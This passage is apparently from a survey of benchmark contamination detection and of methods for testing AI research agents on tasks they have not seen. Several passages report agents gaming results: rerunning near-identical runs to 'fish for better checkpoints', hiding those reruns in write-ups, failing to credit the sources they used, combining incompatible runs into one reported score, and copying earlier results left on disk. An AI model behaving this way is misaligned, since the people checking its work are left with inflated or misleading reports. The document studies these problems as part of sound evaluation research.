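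Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* that ReCaLL's original results benefited from a specially selected passage. The extra passage can also have the opposite of its intended effect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in a rigid format, Shi and colleagues found that it acted as a worked example and improved the model's predictions on problems the model had seen. An evaluator using ReCaLL to pick the seen problem from a pair of one seen and one unseen would have been wrong about nine times in ten.

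The evidence from a single text is weak, so several methods combine evidence from a whole benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, compare three of them:

- LLM Dataset Inference needs a second set of items that the model has certainly not seen and that resembles the benchmark in every other way. The evaluator computes several membership scores for each item, uses part of the data to learn how best to combine them, and then runs a statistical test on the rest to see whether the benchmark looks more familiar than the second set.
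- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases where no such second set exists. A small language model, trained on part of the benchmark, writes new endings for the other items. The evaluator then checks whether the audited model's probabilities help to tell real endings from artificial ones, beyond what the wording alone reveals.
- CoDeC puts another item from the same benchmark in front of each item. On an unfamiliar benchmark, the example usually helps the model predict what follows. The contamination score is the share of items for which it lowers the model's confidence instead, with anything above 80% indicating strong contamination.

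Evaluators who have the model's parameters can also fine-tune it on the benchmark and measure how much its embeddings of the items change. Embeddings of unseen items should change more, since the model still has something to learn from them. In *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025) tested this method on test sets ranging from 0% to 100% seen items. The rank correlation between their score, which is based on these changes, and the true percentage averaged 0.99. This result may overstate the method's accuracy. In one of the three collections, WikiMIA, the seen texts date from before 2017 and the unseen ones from after 2023, so a method could do well partly by distinguishing old text from new.

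*Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) uses membership scores to select benchmark items that are clean for several models at once, so that evaluators can compare the models fairly. The method keeps an item only if it looks unfamiliar to every model compared with texts known to be in all the models' training corpora. The evaluator sets a limit on the expected share of selected items that are contaminated. In a simulation with four models and a 10% limit, about 4% of the selected items were contaminated. Selecting clean items for each model separately and keeping the overlap gave 37%. The guarantee that expected contamination stays within the limit depends on having known training texts that resemble the benchmark, which may be hard to find for an unusual research task.

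### Comparing the original order with shuffled ones

The items in most benchmarks are in no particular order. A model that has never seen a benchmark has no reason to find its published order more probable than any other, but a model trained on the published file may have learned which question follows which. Oren and colleagues turned this into a test. The evaluator joins the items in their published order, computes the log probability of the whole sequence, and does the same for many random shuffles. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model has not seen the benchmark, is then

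p = (shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

If the model gives the published order a higher probability than each of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. Reaching a p-value of one in a million would take about a million shuffles of the whole benchmark. The test therefore divides the benchmark into consecutive blocks, or shards, and shuffles the items only within each shard. For each shard, it subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled versions from the log probability of the published version. A t-test then shows whether the average difference across shards is reliably above zero.

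A major advantage of this method is that the evaluator can set the rate of false alarms. With a threshold of 5%, the test will flag a benchmark the model has not seen about 5% of the time, provided the order of the benchmark's examples is arbitrary. To see how often the test detects real contamination, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, mostly of about 1,000 examples each. The test detected every set included at least ten times, and sometimes one included only twice. They found little evidence of contamination in four public models.

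However, the order test cannot detect paraphrased items or items that entered the training corpus one at a time. On WikiMIA, Choi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.08 between the test's result and the true share of seen items. This is unsurprising, because models were trained on those Wikipedia passages as parts of separate articles, not in the collection's order. Many research benchmarks consist of separate folders of code and instructions, so they may have no order for a model to learn.

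### Prompting a closed model

Many commercial services reveal few or no token probabilities, so outside evaluators have only the model's replies. Janicki and colleagues compared four ways of prompting for signs of memorisation:

- In name cloze, the evaluator hides a name in a passage and asks the model to supply it.
- In DE-COP, the model has to pick the original passage from a list that also contains three paraphrases.
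- In prefix probing, the model gets a title and the start of a passage, and the evaluator compares its continuation with the real one.
- In familiarity ranking, the authors' own method, the model ranks three snippets by how likely they are to appear in a named paper.

The paper tests these four methods on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using passages from scientific papers and Wikipedia. It assumes that the models had seen the passages from 2020 but not those from late 2024 and 2025. All four methods did about as well as guessing. The more capable models gave more answers that count as signs of memorisation on both old and new passages, probably because they can often work out a missing name or choose the most natural wording without having seen the text.

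Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the idea behind CoDeC to work without probabilities. They ask the model for the next token at a chosen point in a document, first with the document alone and then with extracts from similar documents in the same collection placed before it. The extracts tend to correct wrong predictions if the model has not seen the collection, but more often turn right predictions into wrong ones if it has. The prediction changes at only about 10% of positions, so they use the wording that the document shares with the extracts to pick 16 promising positions per document. An audit of 100 documents then takes at most 3,200 requests.

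On 11 open models that had not gone through post-training, this method separated seen from unseen collections almost as well as CoDeC did with full access to probabilities. It worked much worse on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, collections that were very probably in the training corpus scored about the same as material from 2026. The method also requires prefill, a feature that lets the user write the start of the model's reply, and some companies have withdrawn it. The method works less well as models improve, because the extracts can change few predictions when a model already predicts ordinary text correctly.

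### How OpenAI showed contamination in SWE-bench Verified

Prompting can still provide strong evidence when a model reproduces something it could hardly have guessed. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem comes from an issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue description and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. AI companies widely used the benchmark to measure progress in autonomous programming.

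OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description left out, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it did not mention.

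GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1, which suggests that the model had seen later documentation.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had the problem, the original human fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, a judging model rated how much task-specific information the reply contained. GPT-5 might have given the answers away by accident, so another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published cases by hand.

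All three models reproduced some of the material. GPT-5.2 wrote out the original fix when given a short piece of one task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file and function where it appeared. Gemini 3 Flash described details of the problem and the fix, including the exact line numbers, from only a task's identification number.

The benchmark's two faults made each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that requires a function name the task never mentions, while a good programmer who hasn't seen the fix will fail it. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. In February 2026 it stopped reporting those scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro in the same way, it found rarer and milder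 contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

This evidence does not show how many percentage points the models gained from memory, and a model that fails to reproduce a fix may still have seen it. On research tasks, even a positive result can be ambiguous. If a model describes the 2023 recipe against sycophancy in its own words, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether it remembered the recipe or worked it out. Researchers have also tried memorisation probes on AI safety papers, with disputed results, and have found models that had memorised the paper on which a research task was based.

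### How often the tests are right

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a membership test by its AUC, the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen text from the corpus higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Many earlier studies compared old texts with recent ones, so a test could score well by detecting differences in date or style. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this in their October 2026 benchmark by matching seen and unseen texts on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could. As a check, they trained a classifier on only the words of the texts, without using the language model, and it did no better than chance.

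With the texts matched in this way, the highest AUC among 18 membership tests was only 0.68. Two tests reached it, including Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, which adjusts a text's log-likelihood for how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Min-K% scored 0.66, and a more elaborate successor scored 0.56. The two tests based on prompting performed at chance. Without matching, the AUC of individual tests rose or fell by as much as 0.42, which suggests that some of the impressive results in earlier work came from comparing poorly matched texts.

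Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of text. For the more effective tests, AUC averaged 0.86 on purpose-built mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. On academic papers it was 0.50, so even these tests did no better than chance at identifying which papers the model had seen. This is a problem for testing research agents, because the solution to a well-studied research problem is usually in a paper.

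Zarzecki and colleagues tested the three benchmark-level methods, which combine evidence from many items, on 25 models whose training data they knew well enough to check the results. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct.

The methods failed for different reasons. CoDeC could not distinguish the part of a data set that was in the corpus from the held-out part. In an experiment with Pythia, a family of open models, it reported contamination every time, so it was right only for the half of the samples that were training data. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had too little text to learn from. With 2,000 documents per set, its artificial endings were so easy to recognise that the model's probabilities added almost no information. Only 12 of 32 results were correct, compared with 23 when it used nearly the full data sets.

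LLM Dataset Inference did best with Pythia, for which unseen text from the same source was available. On ordinary benchmarks it gave false positives. For example, it classified the practice questions for two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as part of Olmo 2's training data when they were not. This is probably because the practice questions differ slightly in style or difficulty from the test questions, which served as the unseen set. Finding a truly comparable unseen set would be at least as hard for most research benchmarks.

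### Why reasoning models are harder to test

The agents tested on research are usually reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and have gone through a lot of reinforcement learning. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how ten detection methods perform on such models.

Researchers deliberately contaminated a 7-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on questions from six benchmarks, along with answers written by a stronger model. Its average score was 47%, compared with 38% after similar training without those questions. Several methods detected the contamination fairly well, and the best had an AUC of 0.89. The researchers then gave the model a short course of reinforcement learning on other questions. Every method became less accurate, and further reinforcement learning reduced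 accuracy even more. But the contamination still raised the model's average score, which was about five points higher than that of a clean model given the same reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning made the model more confident overall, so the log probabilities for seen and unseen questions moved closer together. The paper attributes this to a common part of reinforcement-learning algorithms that limits how much each update can change the model's behaviour. A simpler algorithm without this part did not hide the contamination until the part was added.

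In a second experiment, models that could already reason well were contaminated with benchmark questions as the last step of training. Their scores rose a lot, but nearly all detection methods performed close to chance. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen, so comparing seen and unseen questions revealed little. A developer could therefore raise its scores by training on a benchmark and leave almost no trace that an outsider could detect.

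Only some kinds of later training hide earlier exposure to a task. Lau and colleagues found that the signal they used to detect pretraining data mostly survived supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation in small open models. Evaluators would therefore need to know both what was in the corpus and what kind of training followed.

### How much contamination a test can miss

When a test finds no contamination, either the benchmark is clean or the test was too weak to detect the problem. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate the second possibility. Suppose that a model has seen a share α of a benchmark's items, and that an evaluator tests *m* items. The authors prove that the chance of detecting the exposure depends on

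α × ρ × √m

where ρ (rho) measures how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen items. If ρ is zero, exposure leaves no trace, and no number of items will help. If the whole product is close to zero, even the best possible test will detect contamination hardly more often than it raises a false alarm.

Since ρ is hard to measure, evaluators can use the efficacy of their particular test, which is never larger than ρ. Efficacy is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of unseen items. An efficacy of 0.5 means that a seen item scores, on average, half a standard deviation higher than an unseen one. (If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, this would correspond to an AUC of about 0.64, close to what the better tests achieved on Olmo 2.)

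The approximation for the smallest detectable share follows from ordinary statistics. If the model has seen a share α of the items, the benchmark's average score rises by α × efficacy standard deviations. Random variation in the average of *m* items is 1/√m standard deviations, so the rise is α × efficacy × √m times as large as the noise. To keep false alarms at 5% and still detect real contamination 80% of the time, this number has to be about 2.486. Therefore:

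smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (efficacy × √m)

For a benchmark of 500 items and an efficacy of 0.5, the result is 2.486 / (0.5 × 22.4), or about 22%. If a model had seen 50 of the 500 items, the test would detect this only about 30% of the time. With eight items, the result is 2.486 / (0.5 × 2.83), or about 176%. Because a share can't exceed 100%, the test would not reach the required reliability even if the model had seen every item.

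| Items in the benchmark | Efficacy 0.25 | Efficacy 0.5 | Efficacy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 352% | 176% | 88% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 25% |
| 500 | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 22% | 11% | 6% |

Research benchmarks are often at the top of this table because each task takes a lot of work to build and run. At an efficacy of 0.5, a benchmark needs about 25 items before a test can reliably detect even complete exposure. Prompting the model many times about the same task does not reduce the number of items needed, because the formula counts independent items and repeated answers about one task are not independent.

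Shihab and colleagues also measured how the type of exposure affects the signal. They continued training a small model on text that included 200 question-and-answer items, each repeated four times, and compared it with a model that got the same training without them. Exact copies raised the scores of the exposed items by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70, and copies with the word order scrambled by 0.44. The researchers detected no difference when the training text included only the answers or explanations. If larger models behave similarly, a research agent could learn a study's conclusion from its training data, and a test based on the study's text would not detect it. However, the model had only 160 million parameters, and the amount of exposure differed between types.

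The formula is poorly calibrated for small samples. The paper used it to calculate how many items would give an 80% chance of detection, then ran the tests with that many. In all nine combinations of model and text that passed the validity checks, the true chance was clearly lower, between 1% and 74%. The formula typically gave only about 60% of the number of items needed. The paper's estimates of efficacy held up reasonably well on new data, so the suspected cause is the normal approximation, which is unreliable for a few dozen items or fewer. The figures in the table are therefore rough, and for small benchmarks they are probably too optimistic.

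A better method was to simulate the whole test on items whose contamination status was known, adding items until the simulation detected contamination often enough. This gave detection rates between about 79% and 92% in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, the simulation never reached the target, so the method made no recommendation. The formula had recommended 22 items for that case, which gave an actual detection chance of 1%.

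Both the formula and the simulation need examples that the model has certainly seen and comparable examples that it has certainly not seen. Outside evaluators of a closed model generally have neither. They can still assume a range of values for efficacy and report the smallest share they could have detected at each value, but they cannot tell which value is right.

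## Tasks from papers published after the training cutoff

Contamination tests work poorly on closed models and on benchmarks with few tasks. Evaluators can avoid relying on these tests by choosing tasks whose solutions did not exist when the developer collected the training data. They find a result published after the model's training cutoff, give the model roughly what the researchers started with, and compare its results with theirs.

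### How the test works

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, built five tasks in this way from highly rated 2025 conference papers. They started with 1,387 papers, used a language model to help narrow them to 90 with public code, objective measures of success and modest computing needs, and chose the final five by hand. From each paper's code they removed the new method but kept the data, the scoring scripts and the baselines, which are the older methods the new one was meant to beat. To check that each task was still solvable, they put the new method back and roughly reproduced the published scores. The agent gets the stripped-down code and a description of the goal, and has to invent a method that beats the strongest baseline.

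The published result provides a scale for the agent's score. One natural measure is the share of the published gain that the agent achieves:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline) / (published score − baseline)

If the baseline scores 50, the published method 60 and the agent 53, the agent has achieved 30% of the published method's improvement over the baseline. ResearchGym instead divides the agent's score by the published score, which can make a result below the baseline look close to the published one. In one task, a model has to learn new categories in stages without forgetting the earlier ones. The strongest baseline had an accuracy of 86.75%, the published method 88.01% and the agent's best run 80.42%. The ratio is 0.91, but the agent fell short of the baseline by about five times as much as the published method beat it.

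An agent running on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Doubling the time and money for the best attempt at each task did not help.

The agent's only success was on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series. It scored 0.589 on one version of the main measure, compared with 0.463 for the published method and 0.448 for the baseline. On the other version it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these results come from a much earlier generation of agents than today's.

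### How a date can fail to guarantee newness

A stated training cutoff may not cover every phase of training. Garikaparthi and colleagues relied on GPT-5's cutoff of 30 September 2024, but OpenAI released the model more than ten months later and may have used newer material in post-training. The release date is a safer cutoff, because a finished model cannot have learned from a paper that appeared afterwards, but evaluators then have to wait for suitable papers after each release.

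Research also becomes public in stages. All five ResearchGym papers come from 2025 conferences, but two had first drafts online in October 2024, about three weeks after GPT-5's cutoff. Because cutoffs are approximate, that is a small margin. Talks, workshop papers and code can reveal an idea even earlier, and evaluators would struggle to trace them all. A group may also publish most of an idea in one paper and the finished version in the next, so the model's training data may contain nearly everything except the final step.

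An agent with web access may find the answer online. The ResearchGym team set an October 2024 limit on web searches and blocked 160 addresses where the papers or their code appeared, but such a list covers only copies the evaluators know about. Answers can also leak from the evaluators' computers. During early testing, one agent found the results of previous runs on the disk and copied them into its work. The team isolated the agents' workspaces before the final runs.

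Some developers do not publish a cutoff. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals by six models with papers from 2026. Four of the models also came out in 2026, and of these only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a stated data cutoff (March 2026). Even a stated date can mislead. For example, two different dates are in circulation for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A task that is new to one model may not be new to a later one. Garikaparthi and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex on their five tasks, but both models came out months after the last of the papers, so either could have trained on the solutions. Unpublished research questions, which Kirgis and colleagues used, stay new to later models until someone publishes the answer.

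### An attempt to rediscover a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can discover a machine-learning technique that works as well as one recently published by human researchers. Owen and Bye (2026) report the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method from January 2026. Distillation trains one model to imitate another. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, and SDPO uses this to help a model learn from its own mistakes.

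The evaluators asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. The agents had to do the whole project themselves, including thinking of ideas, writing the code, analysing the experiments and deciding when to stop. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, which cost thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

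Neither came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeating nearly identical runs. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and left out the gain from repeated runs, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

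The familiarity view predicts this pattern, in which agents make some progress with known methods but do not find the new one. However, InnovationEval has no equally hard task with a familiar solution, so it cannot show how much of the shortfall was due to newness.

### Having the idea and carrying it out

An agent that fails to match a published result may not have thought of the right idea, or may have had a good idea and implemented it badly. Evaluators can separate these explanations by giving the agent the paper's idea.

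Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent short hints that described the core of each withheld method but included no code or settings. No hinted run beat the strongest baseline. In a reinforcement-learning task, the hint was to train a generative model to supply extra practice data. The agent described the idea correctly in its plan, but its generator never produced any data, and the agent scored 71, compared with about 4,100 for the published method.

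The paper concludes that execution was a bigger obstacle than ideas. Runs given hints reached 0.53 of the published score on average, compared with 0.39 for ordinary runs and 0.76 for the best of three ordinary runs on each task. Scores varied too much from run to run to measure precisely how much the hints helped, but the experiment does show that knowing the idea was not enough for this agent.

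InnovationEval provides similar evidence from much stronger models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 between the design of the task and the final write-up. Both models were probably trained on the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Owen and Bye tested these models on the same task and, separately, gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| What the agent knew about SDPO | Model | Result |
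|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, 15% after adjustment |
| Nothing | Fable 5 | No improvement over the baseline |
| Memorised details, probably from training | GPT-6 Astra | The highest score, from a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but still below SDPO |
| Memorised details, probably from training | Fable 5.1 | Tried SDPO, abandoned it after several poor experiments, and fell short |
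| The paper's text | Fable 5 | Still below SDPO |

Even agents that knew the method could not match its published score, so execution must account for part of the shortfall. The best way to estimate how much is to compare Fable 5 with and without the paper, because the model stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model achieved 10% of SDPO's gain without the paper and 70% with it. Not having the method would then account for 60 points of the shortfall, and problems in carrying it out would account for the other 30. Evaluators would need several runs with and without the paper for a reliable estimate.

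Comparing Sol with Astra is less informative, because Astra had seen the paper but was also newer and probably more capable. Owen and Bye attribute Astra's score mostly to memorisation, partly because it searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". The search is good evidence that Astra knew about the method, but an equally capable model that had never seen the paper might also have beaten Sol. Testing both models on another paper of similar difficulty that neither had seen would help to show how much of the difference was due to general ability.

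### Inflated results and unacknowledged sources

Both of the original InnovationEval agents made their results look better than they were. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost the same training run and benefited from random variation. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by chance alone. In the transcripts, both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol's did not mention them.

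Both write-ups also exaggerated how original the work was. They explained the new mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work even where the model's reasoning showed it had used that work. Astra later did much the same with SDPO, never naming it in its write-up. A novelty measure that relies on models crediting their sources would therefore have missed SDPO, the most important source in the experiment.

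Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, people had to check every result, which reduces the time that automation saves. Evaluators also cannot use an agent's own report to decide whether it has rediscovered something. ResearchGym had similar but cruder problems. One Claude Code agent ran two incompatible versions of its method, each good at one half of the task and useless at the other, and reported the better half of each as a single result, which the team threw out.

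### Whether matching published work is a fair measure

InnovationEval and ResearchGym compare scores, so an agent can get full credit for a method that differs from the published one. This mattered for ResearchGym's one success, where the agent found a different method that could complement the published one. Many research questions have no such score, so evaluators can only compare the ideas.

IdeaTaste does this for whole fields. Zhong and colleagues collected the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. Agents searched the abstracts and wrote proposals, usually in groups of 300. A language model then summarised each proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. It did the same for each paper published in the same area between January and August 2026. Another model judged whether a proposal and a paper agreed under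 each heading.

The matching score is the weighted share of the 2026 papers' headings that at least one similar proposal matches. Headings where matches are rarer get more weight. Each heading's weight is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper under that heading. For papers on automated research, *p* is 19.1% for the problem and 3.0% for the research plan, which gives weights of about 2.4 and 5.1. Matching a plan therefore counts about twice as much as matching a problem.

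Researchers do not often match one another either. When Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with each other, the score was between 10.5% and 13.9%, depending on the area. On average, the agents reached only 18% of this human level. They did best on problems and motivations. For example, when DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose its own topics in automated research, its proposals matched the problem in 2.1% of the papers, the approach in 0.3% and the research plan in none. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals raised the scores only slightly. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, so stronger models may score higher.

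Exposure to the 2026 papers did not seem to help. The two models from 2025, which could not have seen them, reached 26% of the human level, while the four newer models reached 14%. The two groups also differ in other ways, so Zhong and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on papers from before and after its training cutoff. Relative to the human level for each period, it did better on the earlier papers in 9 of 16 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance.

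This does not contradict the evidence that Astra used its memory of SDPO. SDPO was a good answer to the specific problem in InnovationEval, whereas an IdeaTaste agent could propose almost anything in its field and had no particular reason to recall any one paper.

A low matching score could mean that the agents had poor ideas or good ideas nobody had pursued. To find out which, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate 192 documents, half proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 50 for expected success and the papers 71. The gap was 15 points for proposals that matched a paper and 26 points for documents with no counterpart. They conclude that unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas rather than good ones that researchers had overlooked.

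This conclusion is tentative. Reviewers suspected AI authorship for 86% of the proposals but only 39% of the papers, and this suspicion may have influenced their ratings. The researchers who wrote the papers had also tested their ideas before publishing, and could read other work from 2026 that the agents could not. Llama 4 Scout had the highest matching score but received the lowest overall rating from reviewers, so matching is not a reliable measure of quality for individual models.

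Using a successful method as the target can also make the test harder than it looks. SDPO worked, but most attempts to improve training presumably do not. A typical research team with the same budget might also have fallen short of SDPO, so an agent's failure to match it does not show that the agent is worse than an ordinary researcher. Testing human researchers on the same task would be a fairer comparison.

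Matching also gives no credit for improving on the published work. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a test based on the work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. IdeaTaste would count a better design as a miss if it differed from the published one. The two tests' results also seem to differ on where AI is weak, since the IdeaTaste agents were closer to researchers on problems than on approaches. The reason may be that the tests cover different fields and models, or that resembling published work and improving on it are different skills.

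Evaluators can also use fields where experts compete and their solutions soon become visible. *Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities* uses Formula 1 car design and the card game Magic: The Gathering. GPT-5.2, the best model on the Formula 1 task, proposed 166 ideas for the 2026 season and matched 10 of 40 real innovations. Competition gives some assurance that the experts' choices were good, but success in these fields might not carry over to research. Another option is to ask models to predict the results of published experiments, as some evaluators have done with recent safety papers. The models then don't have to match anyone's idea.

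### New in date or new in kind

A paper that a model has certainly not seen may still contain little that is new to it. Zhong and colleagues compared the 1,136 papers on automated research from 2026 with the earlier literature. They found an earlier match for the problem in 19% of the papers and for the motivation in 37%, but for the approach in only 3.4% and the research plan in 3.0%. Matches among the 2026 papers were about as common. However, the collection of earlier papers is about 27 times larger, so each 2026 paper had more chances to match one of them closely.

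A specific approach can be a new combination of familiar parts, so the low figures for approaches do not mean that most papers introduced a new kind of method. SDPO, for example, combines self-distillation and reinforcement learning, both of which researchers had used for years. Of the five levels of familiarity, a reliable date after the cutoff rules out the exact text, a paraphrase and the published solution. It does not show whether a task needs only standard methods or a method the field does not have yet.

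In ResearchGym's category-learning task, agents missed a published solution that was only a small step beyond standard methods. The solution modifies low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. It treats the size and direction of each adapter's changes separately, and this variation made the method work. In more than 20 runs, agents also used low-rank adapters but never found the variation. They always added the same standard kind of penalty for changing parameters that mattered for earlier categories. The code they started from included adapters as a baseline, which may have led them to this design.

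Tasks like this one are useful for testing the milder version of the familiarity view. An agent that reliably matched recent papers would show that it could take single steps beyond the literature. That would be weaker evidence about problems such as scalable oversight, where nobody yet knows whether combining existing methods would be enough.

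## Tasks kept private or taken from unpublished research

Choosing papers by date works only until developers train the next model. Evaluators can instead try to keep the solution from reaching the model by writing new tasks and keeping them secret, removing the main idea from a published paper, altering a known task, or taking a question from unpublished research.

| Method | What it guarantees | How the solution can still reach the model | Main cost |
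|---|---|---|---|
| Write a new task and keep it secret | The task's text is not in the training corpus | The methods it needs may be in the literature, and the task may leak | Expert time to write and calibrate each task |
| Remove the main idea from a published paper | The files supplied to the agent do not contain the solution | The paper and its code are still online and may be in the corpus | Days or weeks of preparation per task |
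| Alter a known task | The exact wording is new | The old solution may still work | Little, unless someone checks that the old solution fails |
| Borrow an unpublished question | No published answer exists at the time of the test | Drafts, talks and eventual publication | Help from the researchers, and expert grading |

### New tasks written by hand

In 2024, Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published *RE-Bench*, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks they had written themselves. One task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Another is to fine-tune the language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Each person or agent gets a starting solution, a machine with one to six powerful graphics processors, and a way to check the score.

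The team recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. About 24% of the attempts matched or beat METR's strong solutions. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison is out of date. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have since beaten human experts at several scored research tasks, including training small language models.

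A newly written task may still be solvable with known methods. The kernel task was new when METR wrote it, but programmers have published many techniques for speeding up kernels. Both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, so they may have succeeded by quickly trying standard methods.

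METR then released the tasks, the human performance data and the agents' transcripts. This let other researchers check and reuse the benchmark, but any later model may have been trained on all of it. In their comparison of benchmarks, Garikaparthi and colleagues give RE-Bench only an intermediate rating for protection against contamination. TasteVal, another AI evaluation, avoids this problem by keeping its tasks secret, but outsiders then cannot check whether the tasks are fair. The secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the task to the company that runs it.

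### Published papers with the main idea removed

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) made the 20 tasks in *InnovatorBench* from 14 papers about language models. They removed the part of each paper's code that implemented its main new idea and made sure the rest still ran. They also deleted the code's version history, from which an agent could have recovered the missing part. Thirteen people prepared the tasks, and each task took three days to two weeks. That time included reproducing the original result, which the team used to set a scoring scale on which a baseline scores about 0 and the published solution about 80.

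One task comes from DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method published in 2025. The agent gets the formula for an older method, GRPO, which has a model write several answers to a question and rewards the better ones. The agent has to change GRPO to prevent entropy collapse, in which the model's answers become too predictable early in training and it stops exploring alternatives. DAPO solves this problem and is open source. Even with the solution removed from its files, the agent may already know it if its training data included the paper, the original code, or tutorials about either.

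Wu and colleagues turned off web search for most tasks but left internet access on for those about constructing or augmenting data. Turning off search does not affect what a model learned in training. Some tasks also reveal part of the answer. One task's summary includes the published method's name in the phrase "a GammaPO algorithm" and describes what the algorithm should adjust.

Removing a paper's idea from its code can make a task new to the model only if the paper appeared after the model's training cutoff, as in InnovationEval. Even then, the remaining code can reveal the idea, for example through a setting that only the missing method would use. Garikaparthi and colleagues therefore had people check their stripped-down code for hints.

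The scores in InnovatorBench do not show how much memory helped. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average score, 24, followed by GPT-5 with 12. GPT-5's two highest scores, 92 and 88, were on tasks from a 2024 paper about letting models draw sketches as they reason. It may have seen that paper in training, but it scored 0 on a task from another 2024 paper, about a large set of mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues attribute the high scores to careful programming, such as allowing retries when a request timed out.

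Wu and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4 hints describing the published solutions. They estimated that an experienced researcher could reach about 80% of the score with these hints. If the model had already remembered and used the solutions, the hints should have made little difference. The model's average score rose from 13 to 23 on tasks about designing a loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce), but its overall average fell from 24 to 14, and its score on one task fell from 86 to 5. Wu and colleagues think the model often made mistakes when it tried to copy the given solution exactly. The scores changed too much for the comparison to show whether the model remembered the solutions.

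### Altered versions of known tasks

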